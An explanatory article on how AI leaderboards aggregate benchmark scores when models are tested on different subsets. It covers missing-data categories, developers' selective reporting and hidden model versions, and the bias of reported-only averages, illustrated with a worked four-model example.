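# Aggregating AI benchmark results when models are tested on different subsets of benchmarks

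## What is a benchmark table with gaps, and why do the gaps matter?

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. AIME 2025 consists of 30 problems from that year's American Invitational Mathematics Examination, and a model's score is the percentage it gets right. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 issues from real software projects, and the score is the percentage the model resolves. Some benchmarks instead use a chess-style rating, dollars earned, or an error rate, for which lower is better.

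A leaderboard ranks models by their scores, usually after combining several benchmarks into one number. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (Himmi, Irurozki and colleagues, 2023), an early treatment of missing scores, describes the plain mean as practitioners' default way of doing this. A safety scorecard is a table or grade that summarises how AI models or developers do on safety tests and practices.

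Both start from a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. In a complete matrix, every model has a score on every benchmark. People can still disagree about how to weight the benchmarks, but a difference between two models' averages comes from the models and not from which benchmarks each was tested on. Almost no public matrix is complete, and most are missing many scores.

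A number in a cell also depends on how the test was run. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the published scores of LLaMA 65B, an early open model from Meta, on the knowledge test MMLU include both 63.7 and 48.8. The difference came from the evaluation harness, the software that gives a model the questions and marks its answers. This measurement problem would exist even in a table with no gaps.

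### How empty the tables are

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, built a public score matrix starting from a few recent models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They read each developer's announcements, technical reports and system cards (the documents that describe a model's testing at release). These usually list competitors' scores too, so they added each new model they found and repeated the search until no new ones appeared. They then filled what gaps they could from established leaderboards. In May 2026, the matrix covered 188 models and 316 benchmarks. Only 4,493 of its 59,408 cells held a score, a fill rate of 7.6%.

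For their own analysis, they merged near-duplicate versions of models and tests, then kept only models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with scores for at least 8 models. They repeated this cut until both conditions held, because dropping a benchmark can leave a model with fewer than 15 scores. This left 84 models and 133 benchmarks, with 23.3% of cells filled. Raising the minimum to 16 models per benchmark leaves 53 models and 53 benchmarks, with more than half the cells still empty. If each model must also have at least 20 scores, no models or benchmarks remain.

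The table below shows these figures alongside an August 2026 update and two matrices that Zeng and Papailiopoulos rebuilt from other collections. Some of the fill rates are calculated from their counts.

| Score matrix | Models | Benchmarks | Scores | Fill rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026, raw | 188 | 316 | 4,493 | 7.6% |
| May 2026, filtered | 84 | 133 | 2,604 | 23.3% |
| August 2026, raw | 283 | 712 | 8,713 | 4.3% |
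| August 2026, filtered | 129 | 253 | 4,905 | 15.0% |
| HELM, filtered | 83 | 207 | 9,776 | 56.9% |
| Every Eval Ever, filtered | 653 | 498 | 24,879 | 7.7% |

Between May and August, the number of scores nearly doubled, but the number of cells more than tripled. Some of that growth may reflect a wider search rather than a change in what developers publish. Still, each new benchmark adds a column that starts out blank for nearly every existing model.

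HELM, a Stanford project, runs a standard set of tests itself, which is probably why its matrix is so much fuller. Every Eval Ever is a repository that accepts results from anyone. By May 2026 it covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks with a little over 200,000 results, which fill at most about 0.4% of the unfiltered table.

The scores are also spread unevenly across the matrix. Popular models have scores on popular benchmarks, one corner is almost empty, and developers often report newer models on different tests from older ones. Only one of the 133 benchmarks in the filtered May matrix is a general safety suite. Some models have no row at all. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (Agarwal and Jain, 2026) examined 12 organisations that the Indian government supports to build AI models, and found no standardised public scores for 10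 of them in any of the eight areas surveyed.

### Why a cell is blank

Many cells are blank because testing is expensive. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard tests AI agents, which are models that use tools over many steps. Covering 9 models on 9 benchmarks cost about $40,000, or roughly $500 per cell for a single run, according to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026). One run of GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants, can cost $2,829. One run of PaperBench, in which an agent has to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, costs about $9,500. By April 2026 the leaderboard's operators had also paused adding new models while they worked on the reliability of their results, so a model released during the pause would have a blank row because nobody had tested it yet.

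Both new and old benchmarks can have gaps. The filtered May matrix includes GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from January 2024, and a mathematics contest from February 2026, and few people have a reason to run one on the other. Developers also stop reporting old tests once the best models all score near the top of the scale. Agarwal and Jain found no scores on MMLU or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, for any of the four frontier models they surveyed, while the Indian model Sarvam-105B had 90.6 on MMLU and 98.6 on MATH-500.

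Some models cannot take the test. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions, includes questions with images, so a model without image input has no proper score on it. A text-only version with 2,158 questions has its own column in the matrix. In the Indian survey, the only video model makes videos but does not interpret them, so its entry under video understanding is "not applicable".

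Himmi and colleagues list further causes of gaps, none of which involves hiding a result. They include private systems, limited computing power, privacy rules and incomplete datasets. But developers can also create gaps through selective reporting, which means publishing some results and withholding others because of what they show.

An outsider cannot tell these cases apart. Agarwal and Jain use "not reported" to mean that a test may not have been run, may have been run without disclosure, may have been left out for strategic reasons, or may not have applied, and they say the public record does not let them determine which. In their survey, Claude Opus 5 had the top score on SWE-bench Pro, a hard software test, at 79.2%, but they found no published score for it on three other coding benchmarks. Anthropic, its developer, may never have run them, or may have run them without publishing the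 results.

### A small table with a known answer

An invented example makes it possible to check what a method does with the gaps. Four models, A to D, face four tests, W to Z. These are the full scores:

| Model | W | X | Y | Z | True mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 | 65 |
| B | 75 | 70 | 60 | 35 | 60 |
| C | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 55 |
| D | 65 | 55 | 45 | 35 | 50 |

Every number follows one rule:

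score = ability of the model + offset of the test + residual

Models A, B, C and D have abilities of 65, 60, 55 and 50. The benchmark offsets are +15 for W, +5 for X, −5 for Y and −15 for Z, so W is the easiest test and Z the hardest. The residual is the part of a score that general ability and the benchmark's difficulty do not explain. Only B has nonzero residuals, which are +5 on X, +5 on Y and −10 on Z. B therefore scores 60 − 15 − 10 = 35 on Z, while a model with the same ability and no residual would score 45. The offsets add up to zero and so do B's residuals, so each model's true mean equals its ability. The correct order is A, B, C, D.

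Now for the gaps. B's developer saw the 35 and withheld Z. D's developer never ran the two hard tests, Y and Z, to save money. The public sees this:

| Model | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 70 | 60 | 50 |
| B | 75 | 70 | 60 | – |
| C | 70 | 60 | 50 | 40 |
| D | 65 | 55 | – | – |

Thirteen of the 16 cells hold a score, a fill rate of 81%, which is high compared with real matrices. The example is also simpler than real data because it has no random noise and a single ability governs each row. The single-ability assumption has some support, though. In four blocks of their matrix without gaps, Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that a single factor accounted for between 78% and 90% of the variation among models.

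Gaps do the plainest damage in model D's row, where the only remaining scores come from easy tests on which every model scores high. *The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) expresses this as a formula in which rankings from simple averages become less accurate as the product S × D grows, where S is the share of missing data and D is the difference in difficulty between test items. If all the tests were equally hard, the product would be zero and the missing scores would not make the rankings less accurate.

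B's row is a counterexample to that last step. If every offset is zero, so that all four tests are equally hard, B's scores become 60, 65, 65 and 50. Its developer withholds the 50, so the published scores average 63.3, while all four average 60. We therefore need to know why a cell is blank, as well as how many cells are blank and how hard the tests are.

### Three kinds of missing data

Statisticians sort the reasons for missing data into three categories. The scheme goes back to Donald Rubin's *Inference and Missing Data* (1976), a paper about when an analyst may ignore the process that makes data go missing.

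Scores are *missing completely at random* when the chance that a score is missing does not depend on any score, observed or missing. The textbook page *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* gives the example of a weighing scale whose batteries run out. A similar case for benchmarks would be a server crash that deletes a few results at random. The analyst loses information, but the remaining scores are not biased by the loss.

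Real tables seldom look like this, but the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, comes close. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found that 181 of its 4,576 models lacked complete results. Kearns found no link between these gaps and a model's size, publication date or overall performance, and dropped the 181 models. This check cannot rule out a link between the gaps and the missing scores themselves, because those scores were unavailable. But only about 4% of the models were affected, so such a link would matter little.

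Scores are *missing at random* when only observed facts affect whether a score is missing. In the weighing scale example, the scale fails more often on a soft surface than on a hard one, and someone recorded the surface each time. Similarly, models without image input lack scores on image tests, and anyone can look up which models those are. If nothing else affects which models have scores, the gaps are missing at random.

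D's two blanks are also missing at random. They are not missing completely at random, because they fall on the two tests with the lowest scores. But the developer skipped those tests because of their price and its own budget, both of which count as public knowledge in the example, and not because of the 45 and 35 that D would have scored. If the developer had first tried a few questions from Z, seen D fail them and then skipped the test, citing cost, the same blank would be missing not at random.

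B's blank on Z would be *missing not at random*, which means that whether the score is absent depends on the unseen score itself, even after allowing for everything observed. The standard example is a scale that fails more often under heavy objects. Anyone could have guessed from the rest of the table that B would do worse on Z than on the other tests, since A and C both did. But nobody outside could see the further drop from 45 to 35, which the developer chose to hide.

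A hidden score may be high. A developer might stop reporting MMLU because its models all score above 90, and Agarwal and Jain warn against reading such a blank as poor performance. This kind of gap is also less serious, because the model's other results would usually let an analyst infer the high score. When they do, the blank depends on observed data, so the score counts as missing at random. That classification therefore depends partly on which results the analyst has, not just on what the developer did.

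*Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) calls public benchmark tables missing not at random, without qualification, because researchers choose which standard datasets to report. That seems the safer assumption, but it is based on how people write papers, not on a measurement. The paper's own estimates of the effect changed sign from one group of benchmarks to another.

The public table of the four models doesn't settle this either, because the dash in B's row looks the same as the dashes in D's. To tell them apart, you would need the withheld score or an account of how each developer decided what to report. For data of this last kind, *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* recommends finding out more about why the values are missing, or trying several assumptions and seeing how much the results change.

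## What do developers leave out when they release a model?

A real model's release announcement, the blog post or press release that introduces it, is the closest thing to a record of what its developer decided to report. It usually contains a table of benchmark scores, and many readers never look further.

In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) recorded by hand every benchmark that appeared in the announcements of 139 model releases from 11 developers in 2025. They chose Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI, Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The announcements for 27 of the releases included no benchmarks. The other 112 together featured 231 different benchmarks, which make up a public dataset called Benchmarking-Cultures-25.

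Developers' choices of benchmarks overlap little. Of all the benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in only one release. The most common, AIME 2025, appeared in 46.8% of releases, the tenth most common in 24.5% and the fifteenth in 16.0%. Baack and colleagues counted different sizes of the same model as one release, so these percentages of releases are not out of 139. They are consistent with a total of 94.

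Much of this has innocent explanations. Developers helped create 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models, and a rival has little reason to report its score on OpenAI's in-house test. MMMU, a test with images, is the second most popular benchmark among Western developers but the 30th among Chinese ones, possibly only because fewer of the Chinese models accept images. No benchmark in the dataset addresses safety, a gap better covered under safety scorecards.

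Baack and colleagues conclude that developers use benchmarks as "narrative devices", chosen to tell a story of progress. That may well be right, but their counts cannot show that the omitted scores were worse than the published ones, because the dataset records which tests an announcement featured and has no scores for the tests it left out. It also excludes model cards and research papers, so developers may have published some of the "missing" results there.

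### Were the missing scores worse?

People suspected selective reporting well before anyone measured it. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, a July 2024 article in the magazine *Asterisk*, Chan compared OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o with Anthropic's announcement of Claude 3. OpenAI had included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o did worse than Claude 3 Opus on the other four, but had no scores to check.

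Chan had firmer evidence about the choice of comparison model. Anthropic had compared Opus with the scores OpenAI published for the original GPT-4 in March 2023, although OpenAI had since released the better GPT-4 Turbo. Opus scored lower than GPT-4 Turbo on more than half of the benchmarks they had in common. Chan did not think it unreasonable of Anthropic to use OpenAI's published scores, and the practice is still common. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In 22 of them, some or all of the comparison scores came from other reports. Only eight teams had rerun the competing models under one setup.

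To answer Chan's question, you need a score from outside on a test that the developer skipped. GPT-5 offers one. OpenAI had given ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that people find easy, a prominent place in earlier launches, and its o3-preview model had scored nearly 80% on the first version. In August 2025 it presented GPT-5 without mentioning the test, as The Decoder's *Grok 4 edges out GPT-5 in complex reasoning benchmark ARC-AGI* pointed out. The scores on Epoch AI's *GPT-5* page (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks AI progress) show how it did:

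| Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Epoch's overall index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (OpenAI, August 2025) | 66% | 10% | 150 |
| Grok 4 (xAI, July 2025) | 67% | 16% | 147 |

GPT-5 ranked first overall among the 136 models Epoch tracked at the time, but it trailed Grok 4 on both versions of this test. It had a negative residual there, like B on test Z in the four-model example, and OpenAI did not mention the test. This is what selective reporting would look like, but it is a single case, which people noticed because a rival had done better. OpenAI may also have had other reasons for dropping the test from a short presentation. The omission hid little, since the press reported the scores anyway.

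CAISI, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, made a broader comparison of this kind when it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. It first reproduced DeepSeek's own result on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, to rule out mistakes in its setup. It then compared V4 with leading US models on the tests DeepSeek had selected for its technical report and on others that the report did not feature. This design comes close to what is needed to answer the question, but a model could do relatively better on the reported tests for several reasons. The developer might have hidden bad results, or it might have trained with the reported tests in mind and never run the others. The comparison also depends on which other tests CAISI selected.

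Outside testing sometimes supports a developer's favorable account of its model. Z.ai described its GLM-5.2 as the strongest open-source model on standard coding benchmarks. CAISI (2026) ran software, science and mathematics tests of its own choosing and judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at release, though behind the best US models.

Single cases don't show how common the problem is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), also from Epoch AI, tests for it across many models. It estimates each model's capability on a common scale, on which the best models gain about 0.55 units a year. Epoch estimated capability once from nine benchmarks that at least one of eight large developers had reported, and again from ten that none of them had. All 19 benchmarks dated from 2024 or later, to keep the two groups similar in difficulty. If developers picked flattering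 benchmarks or trained for them, models should look more capable on the first group.

They did, by 0.12 units, or about two and a half months of progress. But gaps that large were not unusual when Epoch split the benchmarks at random instead. The p-values ranged from 0.10 to 0.37, depending on which benchmark anchored the scale, so the difference was not statistically significant.

That is weak evidence against selective reporting, because the method compares whole benchmarks and cannot detect a single withheld score. In the four-model example, A and C have published scores on test Z, so Epoch would count Z as a reported benchmark despite B's hidden 35. With only 19 benchmarks, the comparison could also have missed a moderate effect.

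Attempts to infer unreported scores from the pattern of gaps have also had little success. *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty* estimated the correlation between a score's residual and whether anyone reported the score, but the estimates conflict. The correlation was 0.87 for a pair of image-recognition benchmarks, which would suggest that researchers published their better results. It was −0.90 for machine translation, which would suggest that they published their worse ones, and that is hard to believe. Eight of the 13 fits reached the edge of the possible range, a standard sign that the data are insufficient to estimate the correlation.

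*Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) hid known scores to test how missing results affect a ranking of 30 models. When it kept a random quarter of the scores, models moved by 3.7 places on average. When the chance of keeping a score depended strongly on how high or low it was, they moved by between 5.0 and 6.6 places. Selective reporting this strong would seriously distort a ranking, but it is unclear whether developers are that selective, since the paper says that the real unreported results in its collection remain unidentified.

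Companies almost certainly prefer to advertise their good results. But nobody seems to have measured how much worse the omitted results are, and the direct evidence consists of a few cases.

### Accurate scores can still mislead

The evidence is better on whether the scores developers do publish are correct. Epoch AI compared the published GPQA Diamond score with its own result for the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

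| Model | Published score | Epoch's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large 2407 | 48.6 | 51.3 | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch concluded that systematic overstatement is rare. The test is not very sensitive, though. Epoch's own scores have standard errors of 2.0 to 3.2 points, so a developer could have added about four to six points before the difference became significant. Mistral had not published a GPQA score, so Epoch used a third party's figure that Mistral endorsed. Among the other seven models, six published scores were higher than Epoch's, and the average excess was 1.1 points.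 This small excess could be due to chance or to a slight tendency to choose favourable settings. The comparison covers only one benchmark and one model per developer.

Checks like this are rarely possible. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a project that gathers evaluation results from different organisations, had results for 401 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Only 12 of those models (3.0%) had both a score from the developer and one from somebody else. Third-party evaluations were also uncommon in the technical reports covered by *The novelty exposed*, appearing in only eight of the 40.

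Even if every published score is accurate, the developer may have chosen which scores to publish. An auditor who reran tests W, X and Y on model B would get the published scores of 75, 70 and 60, and would have no reason to suspect that the developer had withheld a 35. Rerunning published tests can reveal inflated scores, but detecting selective reporting requires a score from a test the developer left out.

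A developer can also choose between several accurate scores on the same test. OpenAI reported a score of 88.7% for GPT-4o on MMLU, using a prompt that has the model reason step by step, and showed it beside rivals' scores obtained without such a prompt. GPT-4o scored 87.2% with the rivals' method, according to Chan. The choice of setup can matter far more for newer models, which work through long tasks with the help of other software, called a harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that in 2026 the organisation behind ARC-AGI ran GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. The model scored 62.7% with the organisation's own harness and 99.9% with OpenAI's, but a score matrix has only one cell for both results.

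### Model versions that the public never sees

Besides leaving out scores on some tests, developers can test several versions of a model and publish the results of only one. The other versions don't get a row in the table, so leaving them out creates no blank cells.

The main evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard where visitors type a request and vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that one model beats another depends on the difference between their ratings. Developers can enter unreleased versions under code names, and LMArena, which runs the site, publishes results only for models that become publicly available.

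For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) collected a sample of Arena contests between January and March 2025 and identified the developers of the anonymous models. They counted 27 private versions from Meta in the run-up to the Llama 4 release, ten from Google and none from academic labs. Meta had 16 more on a separate leaderboard for image tasks. Singh and colleagues could not see the private versions' scores, so they do not know how much any developer gained. Several of them work for Cohere, which competes on the Arena, as the paper acknowledges.

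To estimate the gain, they entered two identical copies of Cohere's own Aya-Vision-8B without telling the operators they were the same. The copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, then received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. In both cases, a developer free to publish only the higher rating would have moved up the table.

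LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes much of this. It says that the rules for testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use them, and that Cohere itself had tested nine such models in 2025. It attributes the 17-point difference between the two identical copies to ordinary noise, because their margins of error overlap. It estimates that private testing gives an advantage of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this advantage falls towards zero as new votes come in.

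The point about noise is correct, since identical copies differ only by chance, but it doesn't answer the criticism that a developer can look at both results and keep the higher one. LMArena's point about new votes is stronger. The published model keeps collecting votes on the site, and these are unaffected by the luck that got it chosen, so the bias fades. The operators also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, they would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 new votes had come in. Ordinary benchmarks offer no such correction, because a score in a release announcement stays as it is.

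New votes help only if the model on the leaderboard is the one people can use, which was not the case with Llama 4. Meta had entered a version of Maverick that an LMArena statement, quoted by Willison (2025), described as "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. The standard version ranked only 32nd on April 12, 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

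Mixing versions in this way can produce a row of scores that no single model achieved. Suppose one version scores 80 and 50 on two tests, and another scores 60 and 70. Each averages 65, but a developer who reports the better score on each test publishes 80 and 70, an average of 75. Both published scores are accurate, and Maverick's published GPQA score did roughly match Epoch's.

### Why the best of several tries overstates quality

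Suppose a developer has several versions of a model that are all equally good. Each version's score is its true quality plus noise from sources such as which questions were in the test or which people voted. The noise averages zero, so a single score is right on average. But the developer publishes the highest score, which is usually above the true quality because of noise.

Assume the noise follows a normal distribution and is independent for each version. With ten versions, each has an 84% chance of landing less than one standard deviation above its true quality. The chance that all ten do so is 0.84 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 18%. So 82% of the time, the best score is more than one standard deviation too high. On average it is too high by about 1.5 standard deviations:

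| Equal versions tested | Average overstatement, in standard deviations of the noise |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

The first few extra versions matter most. Going from one version to ten adds 1.54 standard deviations, while going from 27 to 50 adds only 0.25.

In the four-model example, C scores 40 on test Z. If the test had noise with a standard deviation of 4 points, and C's developer tried ten equally good versions and published only the best result, the published score would be about 46 on average. The table would have no extra blank, and nothing in C's row would look odd.

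The same arithmetic applies to the Arena dispute. The margins of error on the two identical copies were about ±21 points. If those are 95% intervals, the standard deviation of the noise is about 11 points, and choosing the better of two copies adds 6 points on average. Choosing the best of 27 would add about 21. LMArena's figure of 11 points for 50 tests implies a standard deviation of about 5, which is plausible because the noise shrinks as votes accumulate.

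The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gives much larger gains, but the paper reports them inconsistently. In one place 10 versions add about 100 points, and in another 20 versions add about 50. Noise alone would need a standard deviation of about 65 points to produce the first gain and about 27 to produce the second. LMArena objects that the simulation's spread is arbitrary. Spreads that wide are more plausible as real differences in quality between versions than as noise.

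When versions really differ in quality, the top scorer wins partly through higher quality and partly through luck. If the versions' true quality varies as much as the noise does, the highest-scoring of ten versions scores about 2.2 standard deviations of the noise above the average version. Half of that lead comes from higher quality and half from luck. LMArena is therefore right that testing many versions helps developers find good models, but the published score still overstates how good the chosen model is.

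### How many hidden versions a lead can survive

The table above assumes that each version's luck is independent. But versions of the same model tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so they share much of their luck, and picking the best one inflates the score less. If their scores have correlation ρ, the overstatement is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.9, the best score of ten overstates quality by about 0.5 standard deviations instead of 1.5.

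Outsiders don't know how many hidden versions a developer tried or how correlated they were. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, therefore start with a model's published lead over a competitor and calculate how many hidden versions the developer could have tried before luck became a reasonable explanation for the lead. The answer depends on the correlation, so they calculate it for a range of values. They use 27 versions as their reference, the number Meta tested on the Arena. In their main scenarios, 27 correlated versions call for the same extra caution as 5 to 19 independent ones.

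Yang and Chen applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard. The top model's lead on the first version of the board was 2.61 times its standard error, which would normally count as solid evidence. With a correlation of 0.56 between hidden model versions, and allowing for uncertainty in the other estimates, the lead would still count as solid evidence only if there were no more than eight hidden versions. With 27, the correlation would have to be at least 0.849. A lead of 3.01 standard errors on the second version of the board still counted as solid evidence with 27 hidden versions in all the main checks. These results don't show that anyone tested hidden versions for that leaderboard.

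The correlation is hard to pin down even for versions that are available to study. Yang and Chen measured five versions of a small Qwen model on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Across all the questions together, the correlation was about 0.90. For the leaderboard's score, which averages the tests with equal weight, it was only 0.46. GSM8K has 1,319 questions against MMLU's 14,042, so its score is much noisier and accounts for 91% of the noise in the average. The versions were also less alike on GSM8K. The correlation for the averaged score rose to 0.92 when Yang and Chen treated whole MMLU subjects, rather than single questions, as the units sampled at random.

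Whether a developer tested several versions matters little for most of the leaderboard. Yang and Chen checked 394 cases in which one model ranked just above another, and in 391 of them the lead was within ordinary noise even if the developer had tested only one version.

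## What happens when a leaderboard averages whatever was reported?

The simplest way to rank models from a table with missing scores is by the reported-only average, which is the mean of whatever scores a model has. One model's average may therefore cover three scores and another's ten. Himmi and colleagues found no established method for such tables to compare with their own. They used this average as their baseline because several earlier papers had relied on it.

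Many leaderboards give some tests more weight than others. If the weights of all the tests add up to 1, the formula is:

reported-only average = (sum of weight × score over the reported tests) ÷ (sum of the weights of the reported tests)

The division spreads the weight of the missing tests over the rest. In the four-model example, each test has a weight of 1/4. Model B has no published score on test Z, so its other three scores count for 1/3 each, and its average is (75 + 70 + 60) ÷ 3 = 68.3.

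Averaging only the reported scores gives the same result as filling every gap with the model's own mean, so it still involves a guess about the missing scores. If B's empty cell is filled with 68.3, the mean of all four scores is still 68.3. The same holds for any weights. Suppose the weights sum to 1, and the reported tests have a total weight of R and a weighted mean of m. They contribute R × m to the full average, and filling the other cells with m adds (1 − R) × m, for a total of m.

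This is well known in other fields. *Joint Research Centre (JRC) statistical audit of the 2025 Global Innovation Index* (Lagüera González, Ravanos and colleagues, 2025) calls it "shadow" imputation, and psychologists call it person mean imputation. *The Effect of Missing Item Data on the Relative Predictive Accuracy* (Perley-Robertson, Pham and Hilton, 2025) points out that it assumes a person would score about the same on every item. For B, this means assuming a score of 68.3 on a test where the best published score is 50.

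### Two errors in one average

The reported-only average ranks the four models B, A, D, C, when the correct order is A, B, C, D.

| Model | True mean | Reported-only average | Error from test difficulty | Error from residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 65 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 60 | 68.3 | +5 | +3.3 |
| C | 55 | 55 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 50 | 60 | +10 | 0 |

The last two columns are the average offset and the average residual on the tests each model reported. D reported only W and X, whose offsets of +15 and +5 average +10. B reported W, X and Y, whose offsets average +5. Its residuals on those tests are 0, +5 and +5, which average +3.3.

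The error from difficulty can occur even when no one is hiding anything, as with D's developer, who was only saving money. It can also lower a model's average. If A had published only its scores on Y and Z, it would have averaged 55, five points below D. But the other models' scores show which tests are hard, so an analyst can make some allowance for models that skipped them. Statistical predictions of missing scores work this way.

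The error from residuals is harder to correct. B's average would be 68.3 even if its developer had never run Z, since the published scores would be the same. The reason developers leave out results matters when we look at many models. If they skip tests for reasons unrelated to the residuals, some of the missing results would be better than expected and others worse, so the errors roughly cancel out. If they drop tests after seeing bad results, nearly all the errors raise the models' averages, and adding more models to the table doesn't cancel them out.

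*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* shows how large the error from difficulty can become. In its main simulation, 10 systems face 10 tasks of known difficulty, with up to 70% of the results missing, and the ranking by reported-only average is compared with the true ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The correlation never fell below 0.77 when results were missing at random, but it fell as low as 0.24 when the missing results depended on task difficulty. That worst case combined the most missing results with the widest range of difficulty.

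This happens because a strong system tested only on hard tasks can have the same average as a weak one tested only on easy tasks. In a calculation from the same paper, both succeed 73% of the time. None of the missing scores in the simulation were withheld because they were bad, so selective reporting could make the rankings even worse.

Randomly missing scores can also distort the rankings, because one model may lack scores on the hard tests and another on the easy ones. Himmi and colleagues randomly removed scores from real collections of language tests and checked how much the rankings changed. When between 5% and 40% of the scores were missing, rankings based on the mean changed more than those from their method, which combines rankings instead of scores. The difference was more than 0.1 on Kendall's τ, another measure of agreement that equals 1 for identical rankings.

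### When ignoring the gaps does little harm

The Global Innovation Index, which ranks 139 economies on 78 indicators, also leaves gaps unfilled, because its publishers want a calculation that anyone can follow. To test the effect, Lagüera González and colleagues, who audit the index for the European Commission, estimated the missing values in two ways and recalculated the ranking, with and without a different averaging formula. Only Botswana moved by more than 20 places, and only when both the treatment of gaps and the formula changed.

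But that table is nearly full. At least 80% of the data are available for 110 of the 139 economies, and the index excludes any economy with less than 66% of the indicators in either half of the index. Before this rule took effect in 2016, more than 40 economies had ranks that could vary by over 20 places depending on how they were calculated. By 2025 the number had fallen to seven, and the auditors credit the rule for the improvement. Even after filtering, only 23.3% of the cells in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's matrix of AI scores were filled.

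The index also averages small groups of related indicators before combining the groups. A missing value is therefore replaced by the economy's average on similar indicators rather than on all indicators. Leaderboards with categories such as coding and mathematics can do the same. If W and X formed one category in the example and Y and Z another, B's missing score on Z would be replaced by its score on Y, which is 60. B's overall average would fall from 68.3 to 66.3, which is closer to the true value but still puts B ahead of A.

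Perley-Robertson and colleagues found that even large gaps in the data can be harmless for some purposes. For some or all of 267 men who had assaulted a partner, they deleted up to half the items from two checklists for predicting whether the men would do so again. Averaging the remaining items ranked the men by risk about as usefully as the full checklists did.

There are two reasons not to expect the same from a leaderboard. First, the deletions were random, so they did not favour anyone. Second, the test was whether men with higher scores were more likely to reoffend, which can remain true when many individuals are a few places out of order. Leaderboard users often care about differences of a few places, especially at the top.

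### How Qwen3.7 Max ranked below Qwen3.7 Plus

In July 2026 BenchLM, a website that combines published benchmark scores into one ranking, placed Alibaba's Qwen3.7 Max below its Qwen3.7 Plus, even though Max beat Plus on 27 of the 32 benchmarks on which both had scores. The ranking also looked wrong because Alibaba Cloud describes Max as the largest and most capable model in the series.

Max had no scores on multimodal tests because those tests use images or video as well as text. According to Alibaba Cloud, the version of Max released in May accepts only text, while Plus accepts images and video. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reports that Alibaba recommended Max for text-only work such as coding and released a multimodal preview of Plus at the same time.

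Alibaba then added image and video input to Max in a version dated June 8. So by July, a blank in a row labelled "Qwen3.7 Max" could mean either that the May version could not take the test or that nobody had published a result for the June version.

A model can win most of the shared tests and still rank lower if it loses the other five by large margins or if those five have more weight. It can also rank lower because of tests that only one of the models took. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Max averages 80 on the shared tests and Plus averages 78. Plus also averages 90 on image tests that Max didn't take, which make up a quarter of the total weight. The reported-only average is 80 for Max and 0.75 × 78 + 0.25 × 90 = 81 for Plus, so Plus ranks higher despite its lower average on the shared tests.

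Someone who needs a model to read screenshots would be right to prefer Plus, but the ranking would mislead a reader who wants the better model for coding.

BenchLM introduced a new rule that filled in each missing score with the average of the model's own mean and the cohort median, which is the middle score among the models that do have a result. The rule changed 170 of the site's 272 scores. Ten days later, BenchLM replaced it with another method.

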